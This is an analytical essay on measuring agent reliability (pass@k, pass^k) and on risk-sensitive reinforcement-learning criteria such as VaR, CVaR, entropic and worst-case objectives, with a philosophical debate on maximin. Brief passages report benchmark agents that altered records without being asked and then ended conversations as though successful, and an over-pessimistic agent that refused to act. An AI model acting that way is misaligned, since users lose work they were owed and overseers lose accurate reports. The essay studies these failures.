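Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of any model, at 93.89 per cent. Li and colleagues use the plug-in estimate to give its pass^20 as 17.60 per cent, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4 per cent. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53 per cent, matches the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all 20 runs (241 of 507), so they seem to have used the other estimator for that model. The table's last column therefore compares the two models more fairly.

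GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but the number of tasks completed in all runs was more than three times as high for Astra. Astra also failed 147 tasks in every run, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 would therefore be better for someone who can retry a task and check the results, and Astra for someone who needs the same task done correctly every day.

Some of the variation comes from outside the agents. The simulated customer words its replies differently from run to run. Li and colleagues also count connection errors and other technical faults as failures, so a single fault rules out a perfect score over 20 runs. A score that requires every run to succeed is as sensitive to one bad data point as a Q-hat estimate is.

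The results also show that testers can easily miss failures. In 81 per cent of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally. A tester who checked only whether the agent took an action and finished normally would have counted that 81 per cent as successes. If testers miss four failures in five, they need five times as many episodes to have the same chance of catching a rare failure.

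Training can improve the average without making every task more reliable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on similar tasks, which raised its average success rate from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found that the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks but fell on 126. Many of these changes could be noise, since each rate comes from only 20 runs. Still, a customer who relies on a task that did get worse does not benefit from the higher average.

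### Similar gaps on other benchmarks

The gap between occasional and repeated success also appears outside business software. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4 per cent, a pass@5 of 52.9 per cent and a pass^5 of 15.5 per cent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its pass@10 was about 78 per cent and its pass^10 about 36 per cent.

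Bjarnason and colleagues tried to remove the variation by making the model always choose its most likely token. Results still varied, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software can change a token, and one changed token can lead to a different approach to the whole problem. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the randomness in how the computers calculate. This can make an agent repeat its failures as well as its successes. The chance of three successes in a row rose for two models, from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent and from 15.2 to 20.5 per cent, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent for a third.

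Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the pass^3 of an agent based on GPT-5 rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered the pass^3 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. A success rate measured under one set of conditions may therefore not hold under another, and the formula for rare losses can't correct for that.

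### Why neither measure gives a floor

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an "optimistic bound" on performance and pass^k a "pessimistic bound". These names are reasonable relative to the average success rate w, since w^k is never higher than w, but the true best and worst cases lie outside the range between the two measures.

When a success has a return of 1 and a failure a return of 0, the worst-case value of a task is 1 if the agent never fails and 0 if it has any chance of failing. An agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a pass^20 of 99.8 per cent, but its worst-case value is 0. So pass^k is never lower than the worst-case value, and it is higher whenever the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Similarly, pass@k is never higher than the best-case value, which is 1 if the agent has any chance of succeeding. As k increases, pass^k approaches the worst-case value and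 pass@k approaches the best-case value, but neither gets there at any finite k unless success is certain or impossible.

Estimating from few runs adds further uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that success in every run doesn't establish that the true success rate is one. With 20 successes in 20 runs on a single task, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 per cent. An agent with a 1 per cent failure rate would succeed in all 20 runs about 82 per cent of the time. In daily use, Claude Opus 5 may well fail every few months at some of the 241 tasks it completed in every run.

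Like pass@k, pass^k ignores how bad a failure is. In 43 per cent of the failed Thinkingbox attempts, the agent made a change that the task didn't call for. The benchmark scores a harmless duplicate ticket the same as a refund to the wrong customer. If a positive return counts as success, Rare-loss has a pass^20 of 99.8 per cent, and would score the same if it lost a million instead of 1000.

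## Criteria between the mean and the extremes

Engineers cannot show by testing that a loss has probability zero, and the literal worst-case objective treats a loss that occurs once in a billion episodes the same as one that occurs every day. An agent that maximises the mean will risk losing 1000 points to gain two if the loss is rare enough. Criteria between these two each have a parameter that lets the designer choose how much a rare low return counts.

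### Value at risk

One approach is to ignore the lowest returns, up to a total probability of α, and score the policy by the lowest return that remains. This score is value at risk, or VaR. Petrik defines it as

VaR_α(π) = sup { x : P_π(G ≥ x) ≥ 1 − α }

VaR at 1 per cent is the highest return that the policy achieves or exceeds with 99 per cent probability. When α is zero, VaR equals the worst-case value, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the best-case value. Heger's α-value is essentially the same measure, since it excludes low returns whose combined probability is at most α.

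Rare-loss has a VaR of 12 at 1 per cent, so the agent prefers it to Steady. The same is true for every α down to 0.0001. Below that, the VaR of Rare-loss is −1000 and the agent chooses Steady. VaR therefore still jumps, but at a loss probability of α instead of zero. It also doesn't depend on how bad the returns below it are, so the VaR of Rare-loss at 1 per cent would still be 12 if the loss were a billion instead of 1000.

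This can be acceptable when all failures are about equally bad. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) gives the example of a cloud computing company that wants to satisfy its customers 99 per cent of the time.

VaR is also hard to maximise. Petrik describes two stocks and three equally likely outcomes. The first stock returns 1, 1 or 0, and the second returns 0, −2 or 2. At α = 0.4, a portfolio's VaR is the middle of its three possible returns. VaR is 0.67 with two thirds of the money in the first stock, 0.4 with 80 per cent in it, and 1 with all of it there. An algorithm that improves the portfolio in small steps can get stuck at two thirds.

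### A limit on the probability of disaster

A designer can also set a floor f and the highest acceptable probability δ of falling below it, and then maximise the mean among the policies that satisfy

P_π(G < f) ≤ δ

This condition holds exactly when VaR at level δ is at least f. When δ = 0, it becomes the strict threshold in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*.

In their work on safe exploration, García and Fernández adopt Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk for tasks that can end in damage. The risk of a state is the probability that a run from it ends in an error state, such as a crashed helicopter. Error states have a risk of 1, and safe final states have a risk of 0. The risk of any other state is the average risk of the states that can follow it under the policy, so an agent can learn risks in much the same way as it learns mean returns.

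With a floor of 0, the agent chooses Rare-loss for its higher mean if the designer allows a 0.0001 probability of a return below the floor. If the limit is 0.00005, Rare-loss exceeds it, but the agent can toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between Rare-loss and Steady. This mixed policy just meets the limit and has a mean of 10.95, compared with 10 for Steady. Under the worst-case objective, mixing never helps.

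Like VaR, the limit doesn't distinguish a return slightly below the floor from a ruinous one.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it depends on both the size and the probability of a loss. Petrik and Du and colleagues use the same definition:

CVaR_α(π) = sup over x of { x − E_π[max(x − G, 0)] / α }

Here x is a target. The formula takes the average shortfall below the target, divides it by α, and subtracts the result from the target. It then uses whichever target gives the highest score. For Rare-loss, the best target is 12 as long as α is above 0.0001. The average shortfall is 0.0001 × 1012, or 0.1012, so

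CVaR_α(Rare-loss) = 12 − 0.1012/α

| α | VaR of Rare-loss | CVaR of Rare-loss | Choice under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 10.99 | Rare-loss |
| 0.05 | 12 | 9.98 | Steady |
| 0.01 | 12 | 1.88 | Steady |
| 0.001 | 12 | −89.2 | Steady |
| 0.0001 | 12 | −1000 | Steady |
| 0.00001 | −1000 | −1000 | Steady |

CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case value as α approaches zero. Steady has a CVaR of 10 at every α, so the choice changes near α = 0.051.

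CVaR at 1 per cent is the average return over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. People sometimes describe it as the average of all returns at or below VaR, which Petrik warns is wrong for discrete returns. In Rare-loss, the loss makes up one hundredth of the worst 1 per cent and 12s fill the rest, so CVaR is 1.88. VaR at 1 per cent is 12 and no return is higher, so averaging all returns at or below VaR would give the ordinary mean, 11.90.

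CVaR can rise even when the worst-case value stays the same. Making the loss ten times rarer raises CVaR at 1 per cent from 1.88 to 10.99. But once the probability of the loss exceeds α, further increases in that probability don't change CVaR. With α at 1 per cent, a policy that loses 1000 in 2 per cent of episodes has the same CVaR, −1000, as one that loses 1000 in half of them.

### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted probabilities

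CVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities within a limit:

CVaR_α(π) = min over Q of E_Q[G], where Q(g) ≤ P_π(g)/α for every return g

The adversary may multiply the probability of any return by up to 1/α, provided the probabilities still add to one. At α = 0.01, it raises the probability of the loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which gives Rare-loss a mean of 1.88. At α = 0.051, it can raise the probability only to about 1 in 506, where Rare-loss and Steady have equal means. At α = 0.0001, it can make the loss certain.

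In a robust MDP, the set of probabilities usually represents the engineers' uncertainty about the true probabilities. With CVaR, they may know that the loss has a probability of exactly 0.0001 and still choose to plan as if it were higher. The adversary in CVaR can't give positive probability to a return that has none, so CVaR never drops below the true worst-case value.

### The entropic criterion

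The entropic criterion uses an exponential to give low returns extra weight:

Ent_β(π) = −(1/β) ln E_π[exp(−βG)]

The logarithm and the division by β convert the result back to units of return, so a policy that always returns 10 scores 10. The criterion is risk-averse when β is positive and risk-seeking when β is negative. It approaches the mean as β approaches zero, and Coraluppi and Marcus prove that it approaches the worst-case value as β goes to infinity. It approaches the best-case value as β goes to minus infinity. In the running example, an agent with β below about −0.042 chooses Long-shot.

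| β | Rare-loss, loss 1 in 10,000 | Rare-loss, loss 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.82 | 12.00 |
| 0.00445 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.01 | −112.8 | 12.00 |
| 0.1 | −907.9 | −792.8 |
| 1 | −990.8 | −979.3 |

With the usual loss probability of 1 in 10,000, the choice switches from Rare-loss to Steady near β = 0.00445. If the loss occurs only once in a billion episodes, the choice switches near β = 0.017, so making the loss 100,000 times rarer raises the switching point only about fourfold. When β is large, Rare-loss scores roughly −1000 + ln(1/p)/β, where p is the probability of the loss. Because p appears only inside a logarithm, even enormous reductions in p barely raise the score.

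For small β, Coraluppi and Marcus approximate the entropic criterion by the mean minus β/2 times the variance. (They work with costs, so their signs are reversed.) The approximation is poor for rare, large losses. It puts the flip for Rare-loss near β = 0.037, more than eight times too high, because the variance doesn't capture how far the loss lies below the other returns.

The right β also depends on the units of reward. A company that switches from counting dollars to cents has to divide β by 100 to keep the same preferences. Petrik considers the criterion often impractical because of this and because β is hard to interpret.

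Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, replaces β with a level α between 0 and 1:

EVaR_α(π) = sup over β > 0 of { Ent_β(π) + ln(α)/β }

For Rare-loss, EVaR is far from VaR and CVaR at the same level, although Su recommends it as a close approximation to both. At α = 0.1, Rare-loss has a VaR of 12, a CVaR of 10.99 and an EVaR of about −310. An agent that maximises EVaR refuses Rare-loss at any α below about 0.996.

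The difference comes from the limits placed on the adversary. EVaR is the lowest mean an adversary can produce with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ln(1/α). CVaR at α = 0.1 lets the adversary raise the loss probability only tenfold, to 0.001. At the same α, EVaR's limit lets it raise the probability to about 0.32. A designer who replaces CVaR with EVaR because it is easier to calculate may therefore get a much more cautious agent.

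### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Instead of changing the score, a designer can change the learning rule. In Q-learning, the temporal-difference error d is the new target minus the old estimate, so it is negative when an outcome is worse than expected. Ordinary Q-learning treats errors in both directions alike. A risk-sensitive version multiplies them by different weights, using a parameter κ between −1 and 1:

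Q ← Q + η(1 − κ)d, if d is positive

Q ← Q + η(1 + κ)d, if d is negative

Here η is the learning rate. With κ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the agent learns only from negative errors, and its estimate for a single choice approaches the worst-case value. As κ approaches −1, the estimate approaches the best-case value. The estimate for Rare-loss settles at 10 when κ is about 0.90, where a negative error counts about 20 times as much as a positive one of the same size.

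This rule recovers from false data, unlike Q-hat learning, which keeps the lowest target forever. In the choice between Road and Bridge with κ = 0.9, the estimates settle near 6 for Road and −0.5 for Bridge, so the agent takes Road. If a faulty sensor then records −100 for Road and η is 0.1, the estimate for Road drops to about −14. It takes 113 normal trips to bring it back above the estimate for Bridge, compared with 23 under ordinary Q-learning. (The agent has to make those trips as exploration, because in the meantime Bridge looks better.)

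Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use an exponential weight instead, which makes the estimates converge to the entropic criterion:

Q ← Q + η(1 − exp(−βd))

Suppose β is 0.00445 and the estimate for Rare-loss is 10. A return of 12 raises the estimate by about 0.0089η, and a return of −1000 lowers it by about 88.5η. The loss moves the estimate about 10,000 times as far but occurs once in 10,000 episodes, so the increases and decreases balance.

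Their method is for tasks without discounting, where the entropic score can be minus infinity. For instance, the robot that loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit scores minus infinity for any β of ln 2 (about 0.69) or more, because the penalty for each extra step then grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks. Su and colleagues' algorithm therefore checks that each error stays within set bounds, and returns minus infinity if one doesn't. They also give a version for EVaR, which stays finite in such tasks at every positive level.

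### The best mean under a cap on the worst case

Coraluppi and Marcus study the entropic criterion partly to see whether designers can use it to trade the mean against the worst case. They show with a small example that it can do badly on both.

| Action | Possible costs | Mean cost | Worst cost | Entropic cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.050 |
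| 2 | 1.01 (98%), 0.01 (1%) or 2.01 (1%) | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.011 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.020 |

An agent that minimises the entropic cost chooses action 2, although action 1 has a lower mean cost and a lower worst cost. This choice is reasonable for someone who dislikes variability, since action 2 nearly always costs 1.01. But a designer who raises β from zero to improve the worst case would at first make it slightly worse.

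Their alternative, a mixed objective, works like the strict threshold in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, except that it caps the worst-case cost instead of setting a floor on returns. In the example, the agent chooses Rare-loss if the floor is −1000 or lower, and Steady if it is above −1000 but no higher than 10. No policy in the example meets a floor above 10.

Relaxing the cap never worsens the mean. Every policy this method selects is efficient, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on both scores and better on one. The designer can find every efficient policy by trying every cap. Whether the method allows a loss depends only on the size of the loss, however rare it is.

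The mixed objective requires the agent to keep track of how much reward it has collected. Suppose the floor is 0 and a gamble could lose 10 points. The agent may take the gamble if it has already collected 15 points, but not if it has collected 5, even if everything else is the same.

### CVaR of the total or CVaR at every step

In a task with several steps, a designer can apply CVaR once to the total return, or again at every step to whatever return is still to come. Du and colleagues call the second version Iterated CVaR. Its equation replaces the average over next states with their CVaR:

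Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α[V(s′)]

The two versions can rank the same policies differently. Suppose Rare-loss loses 1000 only if two independent parts fail one after the other, each with probability 0.01. Its return distribution is the same as before, so the CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is still 10.99 and the agent prefers it to Steady. Iterated CVaR makes each failure ten times as likely, so the loss has an effective probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Rare-loss then scores 1.88 and the agent chooses Steady. If the loss instead required four failures in a row, each with probability 0.1, the return distribution would still be the same, but Iterated CVaR would raise the probability of each failure to 1 and the score would be −1000.

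Iterated CVaR therefore depends on how randomness unfolds over time as well as on the return distribution. Petrik counts this dependence among its drawbacks and finds that Iterated CVaR approximates the CVaR of the total return poorly. He also compares methods on five test problems, apparently scoring each by the EVaR of its total return. On all five, the Iterated CVaR policy scores lower than the policy that maximises the mean.

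Du and colleagues argue that Iterated CVaR suits tasks such as medical treatment, where the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every stage. They compare two treatments and report that the CVaR of the total selects the one with the higher risk of death. However, their calculation is wrong. They give the second treatment a CVaR cost of 0.501 at α = 0.05, which would require the patient to end up "getting better", rather than fully cured, in almost 5 per cent of cases. In their example the probability is about 2 per cent, so the correct cost is 0.2. The first treatment has a cost of 0.43, so both criteria select the second.

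The Rare-loss example does support a related argument for Iterated CVaR. Suppose the agent can stop and receive 0 after the first part fails. At the start, the CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is 10.99 if the agent plans to carry on after a failure and 10.80 if it plans to stop, so it plans to carry on. But once the first part has failed, the CVaR of what remains is −89.2 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, so an agent that recalculates will abandon its plan. Under Iterated CVaR, the agent evaluates the later choice the same way at the start as it does after the failure, which avoids the conflict.

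### Which criteria dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming is the method of working backwards from the last step with a Bellman equation. It is efficient because the agent needs to know only the best score from each next state, not the whole history. For this to work, the score of the full return must equal the score of the scores at the next states, a condition called the tower property. The mean, the minimum and the entropic criterion have this property, but VaR, CVaR and EVaR don't. Su notes that the entropic criterion is the only one with the tower property that also depends on nothing but the return distribution. (The mean and the minimum are its limits.)

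Discounting complicates the entropic criterion, because the agent has to multiply its risk-aversion parameter β by the discount factor γ at every step. With γ = 0.9, β falls to about a third of its original value after ten steps. Late disasters therefore count for less, both because discounting shrinks the loss and because the agent is less averse to risk by then.

To maximise the CVaR of the total, an agent has to remember past reward. For a fixed target x, it has to minimise its average shortfall below x, and the best action can depend on how much it has already collected. Suppose x is 10 and the last decision is whether to take an even gamble that loses 3 or wins 5. An agent with 12 points should decline, because the gamble would raise its average shortfall from 0 to 0.5. An agent with 6 points should accept, because the gamble would reduce its average shortfall from 4 to 3.5.

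Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, store this memory in a number they call the stock. It starts at a chosen value and changes after each reward r:

c ← (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. For CVaR, the stock can start at minus the target. The agent then needs only the current state and the stock to choose its action, not the full history. This approach still requires a search for the best target, and tracking the stock can greatly increase the number of situations to plan for.

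Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the stock with distributional dynamic programming, which works backwards with whole return distributions instead of single values. Distributional methods without the stock can optimise only what ordinary dynamic programming can, but adding it lets them also optimise CVaR, a risk-seeking version of CVaR, and objectives that keep the return near a target. For tasks of limited length, they give necessary and sufficient conditions for their method to work. They also trained a neural-network agent to play the video game Pong, and the same agent could achieve various final scores on request. The Pong experiment shows that the stock can work in a fairly complex task, but it doesn't test whether the agent avoids rare losses.

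Optimizing EVaR doesn't require the stock, because an algorithm can find the best policy for the entropic criterion at many values of β and keep the one with the highest EVaR. VaR is harder to optimize. Petrik points out that its best policy depends on history and that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

### How much data caution requires

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study a family of scores that includes CVaR, the entropic criterion and the worst-case value. Each has the form

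sup over x of { x + E[u(G − x)] }

The function u gives a value to returns above or below a reference amount x. The penalty for a shortfall of t is t/α for CVaR and (e^(βt) − 1)/β for the entropic criterion. For the worst-case value, any shortfall has an infinite penalty.

Mortensen and Talebi apply the score at every step and assume the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. They prove that the number of samples needed grows at most with the square of the penalty for the largest possible shortfall. For CVaR, the bound is proportional to 1/α², so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on α, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

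For the entropic criterion, the bound grows exponentially with β and with the effective length of the task. Du and colleagues note that the results of Fei and colleagues (2020) for agents that learn without a simulator also depend on e^(|β|H), where H is the number of steps and each reward is at most 1. Essakine and Vernade's stopping rule has the same kind of factor.

Exponential growth in β can't be compared directly with growth of 1/α², because β and α measure caution on different scales. In the running example, an agent refuses Rare-loss once the penalty for falling 1012 points short, multiplied by the loss probability of 0.0001, exceeds the 2 points by which 12 beats 10, which requires a penalty of about 20,000. CVaR reaches that penalty at α = 0.051 and the entropic criterion at β = 0.00445, so the squared penalty in the bound is about the same for both. To refuse a loss that occurs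 once in a billion episodes, either criterion would need a penalty of about 2 billion, and its square would be 10 billion times larger. The amount of data needed therefore depends mostly on how rare a loss the designer wants to refuse, not on which of the two criteria the designer uses.

For the worst-case value, both the penalty and the bound are infinite. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, for this score and almost every other in the family whose penalty becomes infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with any fixed number of samples. Their proof, like the argument about Road and Bridge, relies on the jump at probability zero.

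An agent without a simulator has the further problem of reaching the dangerous states. For Iterated CVaR, the bound that Du and colleagues prove on the number of episodes contains 1/α² multiplied by the smaller of

1/w and 1/α^(H−1)

Here w is the smallest positive probability, over all policies, of being in any particular state at any particular step. The second quantity appears because Iterated CVaR can weight a state by up to 1/α^(H−1) times its actual probability. With α = 0.1 and five steps, that factor is 10,000. If w is at least 1/50, the factor is at most 50. Du and colleagues prove lower bounds that also contain these factors.

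## Whether refusing every rare low return is reasonable

An agent with the worst-case objective will give up any amount of average return to raise its lowest possible return slightly. Few people would defend this if the lowest return were merely a disappointing profit. The usual defence concerns catastrophes, meaning outcomes so bad that designers are unwilling to let them happen even once, and it has four premises:

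1. Some outcomes are so bad that no gain makes up for them.
2. The policy in question can produce such an outcome.
3. Another available policy can't.
4. The probability of the outcome is unknown, or many repetitions will multiply it.

The conclusion is that designers should reject the policy however well it does on average. In the choice between Rare-loss and Steady, the second and third premises are true by construction, because only Rare-loss can lose 1000. It is less clear that a loss of 1000 is bad enough to justify rejecting the policy, or that designers should ignore a known probability of 1 in 10,000.

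### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi (1975) gives the best-known objection to the claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain makes up for them, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Someone who lives in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which carries a very small chance of dying in a crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each choice, here a poor job and death, so it requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi calls this "a highly irrational conclusion" and adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

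In Harsanyi's view, the basic trouble is that maximin violates a continuity requirement. Continuity is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, in which a rational person gives each outcome a numerical value, called its utility, and maximises the average. Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. The continuity axiom requires that

for some p strictly between 0 and 1, B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p

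If A is the Chicago job, B the New York job and C death, some risk of a crash must be small enough to be worth taking. The axiom doesn't specify how small. Someone who gives death a utility of 0, the New York job 0.999 and the Chicago job 1 should accept any risk below 1 in 1,000. If they gave the New York job 0.999999 instead, they should accept only risks below 1 in 1,000,000.

The worst-case objective violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory because it ranks a guaranteed return of 10 above every gamble between 12 and −1000, however small the chance of −1000.

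A defender of the worst-case objective could reply that one person's death isn't bad enough to test the premise. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, but they might refuse any risk of destroying a city. But if no gain can justify any increase in that risk, designers have to prefer a policy with a risk of 1.0 in a trillion to one with a risk of 1.1 in a trillion, even if the riskier policy is better in every other way. Almost any action could slightly change the chance of a disaster, so ordinary rewards would hardly ever affect what the agent did.

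The premise also doesn't by itself justify the worst-case objective. Someone who accepts the premise should want the catastrophe to be as unlikely as possible, and the worst-case objective helps with that only if some policy reduces the catastrophe's probability to zero.

### Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in a theory of social justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He argues that they would choose as if an enemy would assign them their places, and would therefore protect the worst-off position.

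But Rawls agrees that maximin is not a suitable guide in general. He gives three features of a situation that make it plausible, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

- The chooser can't know the probabilities, or has only very insecure estimates of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

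Rawls thinks the case for maximin is strongest when all three features are present to a high degree. The flight to Chicago has only one of them, the risk of an unacceptable outcome. The traveller can judge that a crash is very unlikely and cares a great deal about the better job, so Rawls can also advise taking the flight.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but argues that this happens only when those choices also have the highest expected utility, or close to it. When the two rules lead to very different choices, he thinks expected utility gives the sensible one. Rawls had warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere. Harsanyi replies that his counterexamples are aimed at the most basic principle of Rawls's theory, and that the way to compare two theories is to look at cases where their conclusions differ.

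Rare-loss provides some support for Harsanyi. Suppose its designers know nothing about the probability of losing 1000, so they spread their belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. After N episodes without a loss, their average estimate of the probability is 1/(N + 2). Steady has the higher mean return until this estimate drops below 1 in 506, which takes 505 episodes. The mean and the worst-case objective therefore both reject Rare-loss when the designers have no evidence. They disagree only after 505 episodes without a loss have provided evidence that the loss is rare, and the worst-case objective would still reject Rare-loss after a billion such episodes.

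However, this result depends on the even spread of belief, which is hard to justify. Designers who started with an average estimate of 1 in 1,000 would accept Rare-loss immediately. Rawls thinks it is unreasonable to rely on such guesses if there is an alternative, particularly when the decision is fundamental and the chooser has to justify it to others. That is a good reason to distrust a low estimate made without data, but it becomes weaker as data accumulate.

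### How much the extra gains matter

Rawls's condition that gains above the minimum hardly matter is easy to overlook, because the four-premise argument doesn't state it separately. He shows why it is needed with two options whose payoffs depend on unknown circumstances:

| Option | Payoff in bad circumstances | Payoff in good circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 | n |
| Guarantee | 1/n | 1 |

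A chooser who follows maximin takes the guarantee for every n. If n is 1,000, the chooser gives up a possible 1,000 to raise the minimum from 0 to 0.001. Rawls concedes that this becomes irrational once n is large enough, but he argues that such choices can't arise in the design of a just society, because the other principles of justice and the way economies work restrict the options.

A learning agent can't use that answer, because it has to compare whatever policies its environment allows, and two of them may easily differ trivially in their lowest return and enormously in everything else. Setting a strict threshold just above catastrophic returns avoids the problem, because the agent refuses those returns without sacrificing large gains to avoid slightly low ones.

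Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* questions whether rational people in general care little about gains above a minimum, or only "somewhat eccentric persons" do. Rawls's rational person needs enough goods to carry out a plan of life. It objects that it's hard to see what makes the plan worth carrying out if not the enjoyment the person expects from it.

Whether it is reasonable for a machine to refuse every rare low return depends on the task. If a warehouse robot could work 2 per cent faster at some risk of crushing a worker, the extra speed is easy to give up. If a system designs treatments for a fatal disease, higher returns mean more lives saved, so a policy that gives them up may cause more deaths than it prevents.

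### Whether any policy is free of the risk

The premise that another policy avoids the catastrophe is stronger than it looks. Harsanyi explicitly assumes that the traveller has no chance of dying in New York in the near future. Without this assumption, both jobs have death as their worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favour either. Likewise, crossing a street and staying at home both have death as their worst outcome. Taken literally, maximin therefore forbids much less in everyday life than Harsanyi suggests, but only because it can't rank most options.

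Engineers face the same difficulty. If they count every physically conceivable event as possible, Steady can also lead to disaster, for instance when a hardware fault changes its action. If they leave out events below some probability cut-off, they can treat Steady as safe, but they would also have to leave out the loss from Rare-loss if it were rare enough.

The premise is most convincing when the design removes the means of causing the catastrophe. For example, a robot arm with a motor too weak to break a bone can't break one by pushing, whatever its software does, and a program without access to a bank account can't empty it. Such limits aren't perfectly certain either, because the engineers may have misunderstood the system, but that doubt doesn't grow with every random action the agent takes.

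### Gaskett's cliff

An agent can often avoid a catastrophe by doing nothing, and the worst-case objective can make this the preferred policy. The standard evidence is a 2003 experiment by Gaskett, which García and Fernández describe. Gaskett tested Q-hat learning, which keeps the lowest target found so far, in a "cliff world". The agent had to reach a goal without falling over an edge, and chance affected its movements. It always took the action with the highest estimate, but it was extremely pessimistic and didn't reach the goal.

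Gaskett then tried β-pessimistic Q-learning, the milder rule that mixes the estimates for the best and worst next actions. With β at 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, but it reached the goal in some cases.

A small calculation shows how the objective itself can produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step, whether it moves or waits, loses 100 if it falls, and earns 50 if it reaches the goal on its fifth move. The episode ends when it falls or reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a successful walk returns about 29 and standing still forever returns −10. If each move has a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, the mean return of walking is still about 29, but its worst-case value is −100, so an agent that maximises the worst case stands still.

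*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) cites Gaskett's finding that this degree of pessimism does more harm than good. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) cites the same finding as evidence that the worst-case criterion can be overly pessimistic. The verdict is common in the literature, but these works all rely on the same experiment in a small artificial world. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the objective from those of Q-hat learning, in which one bad outcome permanently lowers an estimate.

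García and Fernández report that Mihatsch and Neuneier complained in 2002 that the criterion is too restrictive because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. This alone is unlikely to persuade someone who fears a catastrophe, since the criterion is meant to prevent it from ever occurring. The complaint is stronger when it includes what the agent gives up, which in Gaskett's experiment was the whole task.

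Szlak and Shamir's alternative keeps the learning objective but changes which experiences the agent learns from. It uses experience replay, in which the agent stores past experiences and reuses them. For actions with highly variable rewards, the agent replays the most negative experiences so far. Bridge returns −50 once in 100 crossings and 9 otherwise, while Road always returns 6. If half the updates for Bridge replayed the −50 and the other half came from new crossings, the estimate for Bridge would settle near −21 and the agent would take Road. If only 2 per cent of the updates were replays, the estimate would settle near 7.2 and the agent would keep crossing Bridge. Designers can therefore adjust the agent's caution by changing the amount of replay. Szlak and Shamir demonstrate the method in two grid worlds, so it is no better tested than the criterion it is meant to improve on.

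### Whether inaction is safe

The agent at the cliff stands still because waiting loses only 1 point per step. If each step lost 20 points instead, standing still forever would return −200. The lowest return from walking would be about −134, for a fall on the fifth move, so an agent with the worst-case objective would walk, even though the cliff would be just as dangerous.

Inaction is reasonably safe for a robot parked in a warehouse, but not for a helicopter in flight, whose motor must keep running, or for a patient who will die without treatment. If designers give inaction a reward of 0 because the agent has done nothing, they are assuming that nothing bad will happen in the meantime. The worst-case objective can't correct this assumption because it depends only on the rewards.

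Inaction can lead to the same catastrophe as action. A patient may die with or without treatment, so the worst-case objective gives no reason to choose treatment, even if it makes death much less likely.

### Caution about unknown probabilities

The last premise has two parts. The first is that the probability may be unknown. Harsanyi includes Wald among the decision theorists who favoured maximin or something like it, which he says was the prevailing opinion from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, before its paradoxes became widely known. But Wald's rule still averages over chance, so if the traveller knew the probability of a crash, the rule would weight the crash by that probability and could favour the Chicago job. The rule supports caution about unknown probabilities, which is different from refusing a small known risk.

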